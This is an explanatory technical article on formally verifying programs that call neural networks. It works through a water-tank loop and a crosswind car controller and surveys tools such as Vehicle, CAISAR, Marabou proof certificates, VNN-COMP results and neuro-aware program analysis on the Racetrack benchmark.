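# Verifying Programs That Call Neural Networks

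## What does it mean to verify a program that calls a neural network?

Program verification means proving mathematically that a program has a stated property on every possible run, whereas testing covers only the runs somebody tried. Its methods were developed for conventional code, where a person wrote every line and the programming language defines what each line does.

A neural network is a long chain of multiplications, additions and simple thresholds. Its constants, called weights, are learned from data, so an engineer cannot tell by reading them what the network will return for a new input. Many programs now call one. Christakis, Eniser and colleagues give two examples in *Automated Safety Verification of Programs Invoking Neural Networks*: a car controller that uses a network to identify street signs and a banking system that uses one for credit screening. Most of the code in such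 programs is conventional. It builds an input, calls the network in one or a few places, and acts on the output. The property worth proving is about the whole program, for example that the car does not crash rather than that its sign classifier is robust.

### A loop and a contract

For example, a program might keep a 100-litre tank from running dry or overflowing. On each pass, it reads the level, calls a network that returns how many litres to pump in (negative means draining), pumps that amount, and lets customers draw up to 10 litres.

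```
level = 50
while running:
    x = read_sensor()          # equals level: the sensor is exact
    u = network(x)             # litres to pump in
    level = x + u - draw()     # draw() is anything from 0 to 10
    assert 0 <= level <= 100
```

The last line is an assertion, a condition that must hold whenever execution reaches it. Verifying the program means proving that the assertion never fails, whatever the customers draw and however long the loop runs.

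A proof needs some fact about the network, usually stated as a contract. Under a contract, if a precondition on a component's inputs holds at the call, a postcondition on its outputs holds on return. Suppose the network has learned to refill the tank to roughly 60 litres. The precondition could then be that x is between 45 and 65, and the postcondition that x + u is between 55 and 65.

With this contract, we can prove that the level always stays between 45 and 65 litres. If the level is in this range at the top of the loop, the precondition holds, so the tank holds between 55 and 65 litres after pumping. Customers draw at most 10 litres, which leaves between 45 and 65, so the next pass also starts in this range. Since the first pass starts at 50, the level never leaves the range. The condition "the level is between 45 and 65" is an inductive invariant because it is true when the loop first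 starts and every pass preserves it.

The assertion itself could not have served as the invariant. A level known only to be at most 100 could be 90, and the contract does not cover a call with x = 90. Proofs about loops nearly always need an invariant stronger than the property being proved, and a person or a tool has to find it.

### Why neither half is enough

Program analysers have a standard way to handle a call they cannot analyse. They havoc it, which means they treat the return value as if it could be anything of its type. This is safe, because whatever the network really returns is among the possibilities, but it is nearly useless here. If u can be any number, so can the level, and the assertion fails on the first pass. Christakis and colleagues tried this on a benchmark in which a network steers a vehicle round a map, and even their most precise analysis of the code alone could not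 prove that the vehicle avoids a crash.

The exception is when the program checks the network's answer, which it could do, for instance, by limiting u so that x + u stays between 55 and 65. The assertion then holds for any network, even a broken one, so a havocked call is good enough. But this works only where a programmer can write down what an acceptable answer looks like. That is easy for a tank, but programmers use a network to identify street signs because they couldn't write down what makes an answer acceptable.

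Analysing the network without the program also fails. Without the program to limit the inputs, the postcondition would have to hold for every possible reading, even a million litres. The most common networks use a threshold function called ReLU, max(0, n), and are piecewise linear, meaning they are built from straight segments. For x + u to stay between 55 and 65 as x grows without limit, the last segment would need a slope of exactly −1, and training does not produce exact slopes. The network therefore violates the property at some inputs, though no tank can produce them. We can still prove some properties of a network alone, such as local robustness (small changes to one particular input do not change the answer), but they do not establish whether the tank's level stays within bounds.

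So verifying either the program or the network requires information about the other. The program determines which inputs reach the network, and the network's outputs determine the program's next state, which determines the next input. Christakis and colleagues describe the same circle in a car, where speed and direction limit the inputs the network can receive, and the network's output sets the acceleration, which changes the speed. An inductive invariant breaks the circle because a proof can assume a property of the inputs at the start of each pass through the loop, then show that it holds again at the end.

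### Running code on sets of values

The invariant in the tank example was found by inspection. Abstract interpretation is the main technique for finding invariants automatically. The analyser runs the code on sets of values, described in some simplified form, instead of on single values. It repeats the loop, adding any new values to the set, until a pass adds nothing. The final set is an inductive invariant.

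An interval is the simplest description of a set of numbers. Suppose for simplicity that the network returns exactly 60 − x. The level then stays between 50 and 60. The interval analysis starts with x = 50, gets u = 10, and correctly puts the level after the draw in [50, 60]. On the second pass, x is in [50, 60] and u is in [0, 10]. The analysis adds the two intervals to get [50, 70], so the level after the draw is in [40, 70]. The third pass gives [20, 90] and the fourth gives [−20, 130], which violates the assertion, so the analysis raises a false alarm even though the program is safe.

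The analysis failed because separate intervals for x and u do not record that u is large only when x is small. The analyser therefore had to allow for combinations that never occur, such as a full tank with the pump running hard. Its result is an over-approximation, a set that contains every behaviour that can occur and perhaps some that cannot. Over-approximation makes the method sound, because a property that holds for every behaviour in the larger set also holds for every real behaviour. But a failed proof does not show that the program has a bug. If the analyser instead keeps the relation x + u = 60, it finds [50, 60] on both the first and second passes, and then stops.

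The same trade-off recurs inside the network, where an abstract interpreter passes a set of inputs through the layers. *Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026) states the goal as proving that N(X) ⊆ ψ for a network N, an input region X and a set ψ of permitted outputs. The analysis computes a set A guaranteed to contain N(X), and if A ⊆ ψ, the proof is complete. Intervals give a loose A with little compute, while methods such as DeepPoly, which bounds each neuron by linear expressions in other neurons, need far more compute to give a tighter one.

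### What network verifiers can do

A network verifier tries to prove that every input in a given region produces an output in a given region. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on the field's yearly comparison, where each query consists of a network, a precondition, a postcondition and a time limit. A tool can return a proof that the property holds, or a counterexample, which is an input that satisfies the precondition but whose output violates the postcondition. Otherwise it times out, crashes or returns "unknown".

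Most tools first search for a counterexample, often by following the network's gradients towards a bad output. If they find none, they compute bounds on the output. If the bounds are too loose, they split the problem and bound each piece separately, which tightens the result. For the tank, that could mean treating readings from 45 to 55 and from 55 to 65 as two queries. One 2026 entrant, SuperSimple, deliberately omits the splitting but still settled 1,551 of the 3,373 queries in the main track. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples.

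That is a success rate of about 94%, but it mostly reflects results on small networks. The networks range from synthetic test cases with about 100 parameters, through collision-avoidance controllers with about 13,000, to VGGNet16, an image classifier with 138 million. VGGNet16 accounts for just 18 of the 3,373 queries, while a sentence classifier with about 4,000 parameters accounts for 1,080. Architecture matters as well as size. The networks in the vision transformer benchmark have only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters, because its designers kept them shallow and narrow to make verification feasible. The competition has grown, though. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists 16 benchmarks in the main track and seven ranked tools. A year later there were 24 benchmarks and 13 tools.

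Singh and colleagues' system ran the DeepPoly analysis to completion on a version of VGG-16 with 13.6 million neurons. The largest network that any earlier DeepPoly tool in their comparison could finish had about 968,000. A completed analysis gives bounds on the network's outputs, but those bounds may still be too loose to prove anything useful.

For a program's contract, the size of the input region matters at least as much as the size of the network. Many competition queries cover only the close neighbourhood of a single input. Kaulen and colleagues describe the VGGNet16 queries as starting from one image and altering between one pixel and all 150,528. The tank's contract, by contrast, must hold for every level the loop can reach. The closest benchmark, cersyve, covers the entire bounded state space of several control tasks, with two to six state variables and networks of 1,000 to 4,000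 parameters.

The form of the contract can also be an obstacle. The tank's postcondition concerns x + u, the sum of an input and an output, which the competition's older query language could not express. Kaulen and colleagues describe a workaround in one aircraft-taxiing benchmark, whose designers added a connection that copies the network's inputs to its output so that the postcondition could refer to them. A more expressive version of the language came out in 2026.

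Verifiers also have bugs. Eight of the thirteen tools in the 2026 competition returned at least one incorrect result or claimed a violation without a supporting counterexample, though the winner did so only once. Ladner and colleagues describe a longer-term goal of having tools output proofs that a separate program could check.

### Two ways to join the halves

One strategy, called assume-guarantee reasoning, is to fix the component's contract first, prove the caller correct assuming that contract, and prove separately that the component meets it. *Vehicle* (Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, 2025) builds its method on this strategy and uses it to prove that a model car steered by a network stays on its road. Each proof can use a tool suited to it. Interactive theorem provers, in which a person and a machine build a proof together, handle loops and arithmetic well, but according to Daggitt and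 colleagues, the largest network verified purely inside one has a few hundred neurons. Specialised network verifiers can handle networks with millions of neurons but cannot reason about loops.

The other strategy is a joint analysis, which needs no written contract. The program analyser hands the call to a network analyser instead of havocking it. Christakis and colleagues work this way. When their program analysis reaches the call, it passes the set of inputs it has found possible there to the network analysis, which returns a set containing all the resulting outputs. The program analysis then continues round the loop with that set.

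In the tank example, a person chose the band from 45 to 65 before anyone looked at the network, and it could have been too wide for the network to satisfy or too narrow for the loop to preserve. A joint analysis that keeps track of x + u would find the band from 50 to 60 without help. But if the tank's owner retrains the network, the joint analysis has to start again, whereas with a separate contract the program's half of the proof still holds and only the query to the verifier needs repeating.

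### Contracts that hold only approximately

So far we have assumed that the network meets its contract exactly and on every permitted input. In practice, there is often not enough evidence for this. An approximate contract can fall short of this assumption in three ways, and one contract may combine them.

The contract can have slack, meaning that outputs may miss the bound by up to some amount ε. With ε = 1, the tank holds between 54 and 66 litres after pumping, and between 44 and 66 after the draw. The tank is still far from empty or full, but 44 and 66 lie outside the precondition, so the contract no longer applies on the next pass and the induction fails. The invariant therefore needs enough margin to absorb the slack, even if the assertion has plenty. Rounding alone can introduce slack, because many verifiers assume exact real arithmetic while deployed networks round. Ladner and colleagues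 encountered this when checking counterexamples close to a boundary. They chose to accept outputs within 10⁻⁴ of a violation without penalty, but not to let such a case overrule another tool's proof.

A proof can cover only some of the permitted inputs, such as readings from 45 to 60, and leave the rest unresolved. This is normal in image classification. One network in the 2026 competition classifies 83.5% of the images in a standard test set correctly, but a verifier could certify the answer as both correct and stable under small pixel changes for only 66.0%. Another 6.6% of the queries timed out after 1,000 seconds each. A wider version of the same network was more accurate (85.4%) but harder to certify (60.3%). A program that calls such a network has a guarantee for only some of its calls.

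Finally, it can have a failure probability δ, the chance that one call, on an input drawn from a stated distribution, violates the postcondition. Two of the competition's tools, NNV and n2v, offer guarantees of this type using conformal prediction, a statistical method based on sampled runs. NNV's developers say that this method can scale better to larger networks and inputs than the tool's set-based methods. But δ is defined only for a given distribution, and the distribution is hard to state when the network is called in a loop. The readings that the tank's network receives depend on how much it pumped on earlier passes, so levels sampled under one network may not resemble the levels that a retrained network will receive.

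## How is the proof split between the program and the network?

The tank's network took input and returned output in litres, so one contract could serve both halves of the proof. But most networks learn best when each input lies in a small fixed range such as 0 to 1, so programmers rescale the readings before passing them to the network and sometimes convert its output afterwards. A proof about the whole program has to cover these conversions too.

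### Three lemmas

Daggitt and colleagues write such a program as s(u ∘ f ∘ e), where ∘ means "applied to the result of". The embedding e turns program quantities, such as values in metres, into the numbers the network takes as input. The network f maps those to output numbers, and the unembedding u turns the output back into something the program can use. The rest of the program, s, calls this combination as a single function.

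The goal is to prove a property Ψ of the whole program, for instance that a car stays on its road. The proof goes through two intermediate properties. Φ is the contract in the program's own units, and Ξ is a condition on the network's raw numbers. Three lemmas connect them:

- **Program lemma:** for every function h, if Φ(h) holds, then Ψ(s(h)) holds.
- **Linking lemma:** for every function g, if Ξ(g) holds, then Φ(u ∘ g ∘ e) holds.
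- **Network lemma:** Ξ(f) holds.

The network lemma and the linking lemma together give Φ(u ∘ f ∘ e), and the program lemma then gives Ψ for the real program.

The program lemma concerns only conventional code, so an interactive theorem prover suits it. Daggitt and colleagues use Agda, a programming language that is also a theorem prover, for this lemma, and Marabou, a network verifier, for the network lemma. Neither kind of tool suits the linking lemma, for reasons that an example will make clearer.

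The program lemma covers every h that meets the contract, so the prover never has to represent the network. That saves a lot of work in practice. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2026) notes that the format of PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library, has 3,500 operators. Earlier attempts to put a trained network inside a theorem prover supported three operators and still had trouble scaling.

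### A car in a crosswind

Boyer, Green and Moore set the car problem for a conventional controller, which Daggitt and colleagues replaced with a small three-layer network. The car drives along a straight road 6 metres wide, so its position across the road must stay between −3 and 3, with 0 at the centre. A crosswind pushes the car sideways, and the wind speed changes by at most 1 at each step. A sensor measures the car's position with an error of at most 0.25. The network takes the current reading x and the previous reading y, and returns a change in the car's sideways velocity.

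Here is the same model as a loop, with h standing for the whole of u ∘ f ∘ e and the car starting at rest in the centre:

```
position = velocity = wind = x = 0
while running:
    y = x                            # previous reading
    wind = wind + shift()            # from -1 to 1
    position = position + velocity + wind
    x = position + error()           # from -0.25 to 0.25
    velocity = velocity + h(x, y)
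    assert -3 <= position <= 3
```

The contract Φ has the precondition that x and y both lie between −3.25 and 3.25, and the postcondition

|h(x, y) + 2x − y| < 1.25.

The formula looks arbitrary, but it has a simple meaning. A perfect controller would return y − 2x, which equals −(x − y) − x. The first part cancels the car's drift between the two readings, and the second brings it back to the centre. The contract allows the network to miss this ideal by anything less than 1.25. (Finding a contract like this is a separate problem.)

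To prove the program lemma, suppose the car was at q and has just moved to p. Call the sensor errors b and a, so that y = q + b and x = p + a. Call the network's miss c, so that c = h(x, y) + 2x − y. The derivation takes three steps:

1. The last move, p − q, was the old velocity plus the old wind. The next move adds the network's correction and a new wind shift d. So the next position is p + (p − q) + h(x, y) + d.
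2. By the definition of c, h(x, y) = c − 2x + y = c − 2(p + a) + (q + b).
3. After substitution, p and q cancel, and the next position is c − 2a + b + d.

The old positions have dropped out, leaving only errors. The current sensor error counts twice and contributes at most 0.5. The previous sensor error contributes at most 0.25, the network's error less than 1.25, and the wind shift at most 1. Since 0.5 + 0.25 + 1.25 + 1 = 3, the car ends up less than 3 metres from the centre and does not reach the edge, which is 3 metres away from the centre.

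As with the tank, the assertion is too weak to be the inductive invariant. A car at 2.9 moving outwards at 5 metres per step is on the road now but off it at the next step. One invariant that works has three parts, all true at the top of the loop: the position is strictly between −3 and 3, the latest reading is within 0.25 of it, and position + velocity + wind is strictly between −2 and 2. That sum is where the car would go next if the wind did not change. A wind shift of at most 1 still leaves the car on the road, so the new reading is between −3.25 and 3.25 and the precondition holds. After the call, the new sum is c − 2a + b, whose size is again below 1.25 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 2.

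A short example shows how much of the road's width a perfect controller can need. Suppose the wind shifts by +1 three times in a row. The car first moves to 1, and the sensor reads 1.25. The controller sets the velocity to −2.5, which brings the car to 0.5, but the sensor now errs the other way and reads 0.25. The controller therefore brakes the leftward motion too much, and the third shift carries the car to 1.75. This is the worst case for a perfect controller, because both sensor errors and the wind shift are at their limits and their effects push the car the same way. The remaining 1.25 metres are left for the network's error. If the contract allowed an error of 1.26, some function that met it could put the car off the road.

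The model limits how fast the wind can change but not how strong it can become. It also makes staying on the road easier by putting no limit on the car's sideways velocity. After a hundred shifts of +1, the wind speed is 100, and the car stays on the road only by moving at about 100 metres per step the other way. The model also samples the car's state only once per step. Daggitt and colleagues call the example a toy, chosen because it fits in a paper, but it includes a guarantee with no time limit, which is the feature that matters here.

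### Why metres are a problem

The contract so far is in metres, but the network verifier needs a statement about the network's actual inputs, x′ and y′. In the example, the embedding computes these from x and y by mapping the range −4 to 4 onto 0 to 1, so x′ = (x + 4)/8 and y′ = (y + 4)/8. The unembedding does nothing in this case.

For the car, a few lines of algebra supply it. Readings from −3.25 to 3.25 become inputs from 0.09375 to 0.90625. Since x = 8x′ − 4 and y = 8y′ − 4, the term 2x − y becomes 16x′ − 8y′ − 4. The condition Ξ is therefore

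2.75 < f(x′, y′) + 16x′ − 8y′ < 5.25

for all x′ and y′ in that range. Nobody would guess from this formula that it concerns a car on a road.

A mistake at this point can invalidate the whole proof even if both halves are correct, because the verifier and the theorem prover may have been used to prove things about different functions. Suppose the deployed code maps −5 to 5 onto 0 to 1, but the person who wrote the verifier's query assumed −4 to 4. Every reading would then reach the network scaled to four-fifths of its true value. A network that was perfect on the verifier's scale would in effect return 0.8y − 1.6x. At x = 3.25 and y = −3.25, it would miss the ideal by 1.95, far more than the contract allows.

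In the general case, neither network verifiers nor theorem provers offer a practical way to prove the linking lemma. Program quantities may be discrete, such as the position of a switch, and e and u may contain arbitrary computation. According to Daggitt and colleagues, network verifiers are not designed to reason about either. Theorem provers can, but the user would have to write out Ξ by hand, in numbers with no evident meaning, and Ξ gets longer with the number of inputs, which can reach tens of thousands. Daggitt and colleagues call this lack of a practical method the embedding gap. Without one, people write the specification separately for training, for the verifier and for the prover, and check by eye that the versions agree.

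In earlier work described by Daggitt and colleagues (2026), Teuber and colleagues proved the control half in KeYmaera X, a prover for physical systems, and the network half in another tool. They then joined the two proofs on paper, so no machine checked that the network property proved in one was the property assumed in the other.

Discrete inputs cause a different difficulty. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt et al., 2025) gives the example of an input that is either "Yes" or "No", which the program encodes as 0 or 1. A query can restrict the input to exactly these two values, but each either-or constraint greatly increases the computation needed for verification. The usual solution is to allow every value from 0 to 1. This over-approximation is sound, but the verifier may reject the network because of an input like 0.005, which the program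 can never produce.

### One specification, three translations

Daggitt and colleagues built a tool called Vehicle to bridge the gap. The user writes a single specification file. For the car, the file declares the network's type (two numbers in, one out), defines the normalisation, and states the precondition and postcondition in metres. A control engineer who knows nothing about machine learning can therefore check the file. Vehicle then translates it for training, the network verifier and the theorem prover.

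Training comes first because networks often fail to learn such a property from data alone. Vehicle turns the property into a loss function, whose value training tries to reduce. It uses a differentiable logic, which replaces "true or false" with a number that measures how false a statement is. For the car, the loss at one pair of readings could be the amount by which |h(x, y) + 2x − y| exceeds 1.25, or zero if it does not. The precondition sets the range from which training draws its readings.

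A low loss does not guarantee that the network meets the contract everywhere, and the logics used in training are unfinished. Komendantskaya notes in *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) that only one of several known fuzzy logics has a sound and complete treatment of "for all", and that its operations are not continuous, which makes it unsuitable for the usual training algorithms. These gaps do little harm to the final proof, because a verifier checks the finished network however it was trained.

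Vehicle does the algebra of the previous section automatically when it prepares queries for the verifier, Marabou. It rewrites every quantity in metres in terms of the network's inputs and outputs, using standard methods for eliminating variables from linear equations and inequalities. It also negates the property, because Marabou searches for violations. The car's contract becomes two queries. In the first, Marabou searches for a permitted input at which f(x′, y′) + 16x′ − 8y′ is at least 5.25, and in the second, for one at which it is at most 2.75. If neither query has a solution, the contract holds. If Marabou finds a solution, Vehicle converts it back to metres, so the user sees a pair of sensor readings.

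Vehicle cannot verify anything that Marabou cannot. Marabou accepts only linear constraints, and Vehicle reports an error when a specification contains anything else. This excludes some natural contracts, such as Komendantskaya's example of a car that follows another. The network must brake at least as hard as a constant B whenever the gap exceeds v²/2B, where v is the relative speed, and squaring v makes the condition non-linear. NCubeV, the network verifier that Teuber and colleagues used, supports polynomial constraints, but Vehicle has no connection to it in the published work.

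The third translation produces Agda code. This code states the contract so that the Agda proof about the loop can use it, and declares the network as a postulate, which gives Agda the network's type and no other information about it. A macro takes the place of a proof that the network meets the contract. The macro is a piece of code that runs while Agda checks the file and queries Vehicle to find out whether verification succeeded.

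Agda users recheck their files several times a minute, so running Marabou each time would be impractical. Vehicle instead saves the queries and their results to disk, along with a hash of the network file, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes. If someone retrains the network after verification, the hashes no longer match and the Agda proof correctly fails.

In the 2026 paper, Daggitt and colleagues extended this to three more provers: Rocq, Isabelle/HOL and Imandra. They proved the car theorem in all four. Each translation took between 720 and 981 lines of code inside Vehicle, plus supporting libraries on the prover's side. Only the Agda and Rocq versions read the stored results, so users of the other two must keep the proof consistent with the network file themselves.

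The choice of prover matters because some proofs about physical systems need mathematics that only certain provers have in their libraries. The same paper uses Rocq's analysis libraries to prove that a medical device controlled by a neural network and described by differential equations stays safe indefinitely. To the researchers' knowledge, this is the first such result in a general-purpose prover.

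### Putting the conversion inside the network

Vehicle rewrites the contract in the network's units and leaves the network unchanged. CAISAR, described in *The CAISAR Platform* (Alberti, Bobot and colleagues, 2025), instead keeps the contract in the original units and adds the conversion to the network, as extra operations before its first layer and after its last. The verifier then receives a slightly larger network that takes unscaled inputs.

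Users write CAISAR specifications in WhyML, the language of Why3, an established platform for proving conventional programs. WhyML already has contracts, with `requires` for preconditions and `ensures` for postconditions. The main example is ACAS Xu, a set of aircraft collision-avoidance networks and the oldest benchmark in the field. One of its properties is that the network's score for the advice "clear of conflict" must not exceed 1,500 when the intruder is distant and slow. The file that verifiers normally receive gives this limit as about 3.99, without explanation. The CAISAR version states 1,500 and spells out the conversion.

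CAISAR's route has two advantages over Vehicle's. It can send one specification to nine verification tools. It can also combine several networks into one, which lets a user ask whether two networks always give nearly the same answer, or what happens when one network's output is the next one's input.

Including the conversion in the network slows verification. Alberti and colleagues ran ten ACAS Xu properties in both forms. The verifier PyRAT settled six in the usual form, but only two when the conversion was part of the network, and it ran out of time on the rest. The verifier nnenum slowed down much less, though it crashed on three of the converted properties because of a bug in how it reads network files. Part of the slowdown arises because CAISAR splits the input into separate numbers before converting them, while verifiers work best on whole arrays.

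Some results were also wrong. Marabou's Python interface returned counterexamples to three converted properties that hold in their original form. On a fourth property, it found a counterexample even in the usual form, while Marabou itself proved that none exists. Running the network on a claimed counterexample quickly exposes this kind of error. A false claim that no counterexample exists would be much harder to catch, and a safety proof depends on that claim being correct.

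How far CAISAR closes the embedding gap depends on what the gap includes. Cordeiro and colleagues, writing some months earlier, credited only Vehicle with addressing it. CAISAR now handles conversions that consist of simple arithmetic, which is enough for the car example. But the published examples verify only the networks and the code immediately around them. None proves a property of a loop that calls the network, although Why3 is designed to verify conventional programs.

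### What the prover takes on trust

Agda checks every step of an ordinary Agda proof. In the car proof, it checks the induction but not the claim that the network meets its contract, so anyone who relies on the result must trust something other than Agda for that claim.

They must trust Vehicle's translations, since a mismatch between the metres in the Agda file and the numbers in the query would bring back the problem Vehicle is meant to solve. The evidence that the translations are correct is fairly good. Daggitt and colleagues proved in Agda that the translations for training and for the verifier preserve the specification's meaning, but they had not proved this for the translation to the prover. The 2026 paper adds a written proof for that translation, which assumes that certain parts of the compiler, such as its type-checker, work correctly. It also argues that the risk is low because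 Vehicle's language is so much smaller than a prover's.

They must also trust that the network on the car is the one whose hash Vehicle stored, and that the car's code normalises its readings exactly as the specification states. Vehicle, like many verifiers, also assumes exact real arithmetic.

The largest assumption is that the verifier is correct. If Marabou wrongly reports that a query has no solution, Vehicle records a success and Agda accepts the theorem. The hash cannot detect this error, because it shows only that the network has not changed since Marabou ran.

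### Certificates that a small program can check

Komendantskaya argues that proving a network verifier correct directly would be close to infeasible, because mature verifiers are large programs optimised for speed. Instead, the verifier can output a certificate with each result for a much simpler program to check. People who rely on the result then need to trust the checker but not the verifier. Developers of general-purpose logic solvers adopted this solution earlier for the same reason.

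A counterexample is enough to prove that a property fails. Certifying that no counterexample exists is harder, and *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (Isac, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) develops a certificate for this case in Marabou. The certificate builds on Marabou's search. A ReLU network amounts to a set of linear equations, lower and upper bounds on each quantity, and a rule for each neuron that its output is max(0, n), where n is its input. Marabou removes these rules by splitting a neuron into two cases, active with output n or inactive with output 0. If no counterexample exists, then once Marabou has split enough neurons, each branch contains a linear problem with no solution.

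By the Farkas lemma, a classical result about linear systems, an unsolvable system always has a short proof that it is unsolvable, in the form of a combination of its equations that contradicts the bounds on its variables. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2024), in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*, illustrate this with a tiny network whose output is z = 2v₂ − v₁, where v₁ and v₂ are the outputs of two ReLU neurons. The claim to be proved is that z never lies between 4 and 5 when the inputs lie between 0 and 1.

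If a counterexample exists in the branch where v₂ is inactive, then v₂ = 0, v₁ is at least 0 and z is at least 4, so 2v₂ − v₁ − z is at most −4. But the network's third equation makes this expression equal to 0, which is a contradiction. The certificate for a branch is a list of multipliers, one for each equation. In this branch, the multiplier is 1 for the third equation and 0 for the others.

The full certificate is a tree that records every split, with such a list at the end of each branch. The checker confirms that each split covers both cases and that each list produces a contradiction. It also checks any bounds that Marabou tightened. These checks need only multiplication, addition and comparison, with no searching.

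The first checker was a C++ program that used floating-point arithmetic, so users still had to trust its rounding and its code. Desmartin and colleagues rewrote it in Imandra, which computes with exact numbers and can both run a program and prove theorems about it. They proved that if the checker accepts the multipliers for a linear problem, that problem has no solution. Komendantskaya calls this the first certified proof checker for neural network verification, but Desmartin and colleagues claim only that its core is certified. They proved some properties of the code that handles splits and tightened bounds, and left certifying the whole program to future work. The exact arithmetic also makes the checker slower.

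The number of branches can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, and the certificate grows with it. Better engineering probably can't remove this limit, because a method that always gave short certificates would prove that NP = coNP. Whether the two are equal is a major open problem in complexity theory, and most researchers expect that they are not. The limit is unlikely to matter for a controller as small as the car's.

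In the car example, a certificate would let us trust a checker instead of Marabou's search. It would not show that the query matches the contract in metres or that the car runs the verified network. Vehicle's developers said in 2025 that they were exploring certificates, but the 2026 version still relies on stored results and hashes instead.

Cordeiro and colleagues, who include developers of Vehicle, CAISAR and Marabou, attribute these difficulties to poor language design. They first criticize the standard formats. The competition's query language at the time had no formal definition of what a query means, and it needed a couple of thousand lines to express a robustness property that takes one line of mathematics. ONNX, the standard file format for networks, describes some of its operations in a single informal sentence. No one can prove a translation correct unless its source and target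 both have exact meanings.

They list five things a framework should provide: a specification language with a rigorous meaning, a way to bridge the embedding gap, a link from the verified network to the one that actually runs, proof certificates, and training towards the specification. In their comparison, no tool had all five. Vehicle had all but the certificates and the link to the running network, while CAISAR and Marabou had two each. α,β-CROWN, the competition's regular winner, had none.

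Their ideal is a single language for writing the training code, the network and the proofs, so that the type-checker would catch every mismatch. They doubt this is realistic soon, because the existing tools have too large a head start. For now, they propose keeping the tools separate, with a formal specification of each tool's behaviour and, ideally, a certificate with every result it passes on.

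## Can one analysis cover the program and the network together?

The car's contract fits on one line because a good steering correction is a simple function of two readings. Many tasks have no such formula. A network that steers a vehicle across a map full of obstacles, for example, would need a contract that lists the safe accelerations for every position and speed.

A joint analysis does without such a list. Christakis and colleagues published theirs in 2021 under the name neuro-aware program analysis.

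### What happens at the call

The program analyser, Crab, runs the code on sets of values in the usual way until it reaches a call o = nn(i₁, …, iₙ). At that point it has a description d of all the values the program's variables can have. It then takes five steps:

1. It projects d onto the inputs, keeping only the part that concerns i₁ to iₙ.
2. It converts this part into the form that the network analyser uses.
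3. The network analyser runs the network on the converted set and computes a set containing every possible output.
4. Crab converts the output set back into its own form.
5. It returns to the full description d, havocs o, and intersects the result with the converted output set.

Without a network analyser, Crab would have to stop after havocking o. The intersection narrows o to values the network might return, while d keeps everything known about the other variables. Crab then continues analysing the loop, and repeats the five steps whenever a pass produces new inputs to the network call.

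The network analyser can use any method, as long as its output set includes every output the network could produce. Christakis and colleagues tried DeepSymbol and Eran, two tools built to check the robustness of networks in isolation.

This arrangement also removes much of the embedding gap. In the test program, the code stores whole numbers, while the network takes normalised fractions. A layer between the two analysers converts one to the other at each call, so nobody has to write a condition in the network's units. But the proof depends on that layer matching the conversion in the deployed program.

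### How a conversion can lose the proof

Steps 2 and 4 may enlarge the set. This is sound, but it can make the proof fail. Christakis and colleagues give the example of a network that chooses one of eight moves, numbered 0 to 7. Suppose the network analyser finds that only moves 1 and 7 are possible. If Crab describes numbers by intervals, it must use the interval from 1 to 7, which adds five moves that the network never makes. If one of them leads into a wall, Crab reports a possible crash.

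The numbers are only labels, so the moves numbered between 1 and 7 need not resemble move 1 or move 7. Christakis and colleagues therefore configured Crab to use Boxes, a form of description that can combine intervals with "and", "or" and "not". Boxes can record that o is 1 or 7.

They also had to change how Crab reads arrays. The program stores its map in arrays, and common methods use one description for many array entries, which would mix walls with open road. They added a lookup for arrays that never change after the program fills them. For instance, if an array holds 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13 and the index is between 0 and 6, the lookup collects the seven possible entries and finds that the result is at most 8. The mechanism is the same as for the network, and would suit other code that a general analyser handles badly.

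Boxes are too imprecise to prove that the car in the crosswind stays on the road. Suppose the car has a perfect controller, which returns y − 2x, and the analyser uses intervals. After the first move, the position is in [−1, 1], the reading x is in [−1.25, 1.25], and y is 0, so the velocity is in [−2.5, 2.5]. By the second move, the wind is in [−2, 2]. Adding the intervals for position, velocity and wind gives a position anywhere in [−5.5, 5.5], but the road ends at −3 and 3. In fact the car can't be more than 1.5 metres from the centre then, because the controller's correction cancels the earlier wind that pushed the car off centre.

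Splitting the intervals into smaller boxes would delay the false alarm but not prevent it. The wind can grow without limit, and the velocity grows with it in the opposite direction. Any finite set of boxes covering all these cases includes one in which both are unlimited, and that box also contains cases where a strong wind and the velocity point in the same direction.

The analyser would need a description that relates variables to each other, such as Polyhedra, which records linear inequalities. It could then express the invariant from the previous section, that position + velocity + wind stays between −2 and 2. But the network analyser would also have to return a bound on h(x, y) + 2x − y instead of h(x, y) alone, and the conversion in step 4 would have to preserve that bound.

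### The Racetrack experiments

Christakis and colleagues tested the method on Racetrack, a standard problem in research on automated decision-making. A vehicle starts in one cell of a grid and must reach a goal cell without hitting an obstacle. At each step, a network chooses the acceleration and the program moves the vehicle. The program is about 400 lines of C. The network has 14 inputs, 9 outputs and 64 neurons in each hidden layer. The inputs describe the vehicle's position, velocity and distances to goals and obstacles.

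The loop runs for at most 50 steps, so an assertion after the loop can check whether the vehicle reaches a goal. For each start cell, the analysis can prove that the vehicle always reaches a goal, prove only that it never crashes (it might drive in circles), or prove neither.

If the vehicle were perfectly predictable, one could run the program from each cell, so the researchers added noise. In most experiments, the program may ignore the network at any step and set the acceleration to zero, except when the vehicle is within a set distance of an obstacle. Each such step has two possible outcomes, so the number of possible journeys grows exponentially. The 26 variants differ in the map, the noise, how well the network was trained, and whether the program checks the network's outputs.

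Crab alone, assuming the network could return any value, proved nothing for any start cell on any of the three maps. The joint analysis succeeded for most start cells. The table gives the results for well-trained networks, with the noise switched off within three cells of an obstacle.

| Map | Network analyser | Cells proved to reach a goal | Cells proved only not to crash | Average time per start cell |
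|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small (12 × 35) | DeepSymbol | 216 | 1 | 14 min 53 s |
| Small (12 × 35) | Eran | 214 | 7 | 8 min 11 s |
| Big (30 × 33) | DeepSymbol | 455 | 0 | 18 min 55 s |
| Big (30 × 33) | Eran | 459 | 4 | 16 min 42 s |
| Ring (45 × 50) | DeepSymbol | 499 | 6 | 11 min 33 s |
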